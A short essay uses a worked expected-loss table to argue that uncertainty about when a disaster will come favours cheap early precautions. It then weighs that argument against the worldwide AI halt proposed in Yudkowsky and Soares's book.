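Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, and a disaster without it would cost $100 billion. Starting now costs $4 billion more than starting in two years, when the tools will be cheaper. The disaster is certain to come eventually, at a constant hazard rate, but the average wait could be 10, 40 or 100 years.

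| Average wait | Chance it comes too soon, if work starts now | If work starts in two years | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 39% | $13.4 billion |
| 40 years | 7% | 12% | $4.5 billion |
| 100 years | 3% | 5% | $1.9 billion |

Starting now is clearly worth $4 billion if the average wait is 10 years, barely worth it at 40, and not worth it at 100. The forecast that it will happen eventually is the same in every row, so that forecast alone can't determine whether to start now.

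Now suppose the government thinks that waits of 10 and 100 years are equally likely. Its expected loss from waiting is the average of $13.4 billion and $1.9 billion, or about $7.7 billion, so it should start now. If it had averaged the two waits and planned for 55 years, it would have estimated the loss at $3.4 billion and decided to wait. The 10-year possibility matters more because two years make a bigger difference when the wait is short.

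Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is far away, and that people may not know the date until it is too late to respond. Governments that wait for a reliable date may never act.

This is a strong argument for precautions that are small compared with the possible loss. It is harder to apply to the worldwide halt that the book proposes. If starting now cost an extra $10 billion instead of $4 billion, the unsure government in the example should wait. A halt would also delay the medical advances that Amodei hopes for, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a halt answer that human extinction would be a far greater loss than anything in the table. But the earlier a halt begins, the longer every country has to keep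 to it, so even its supporters need some idea of the date.
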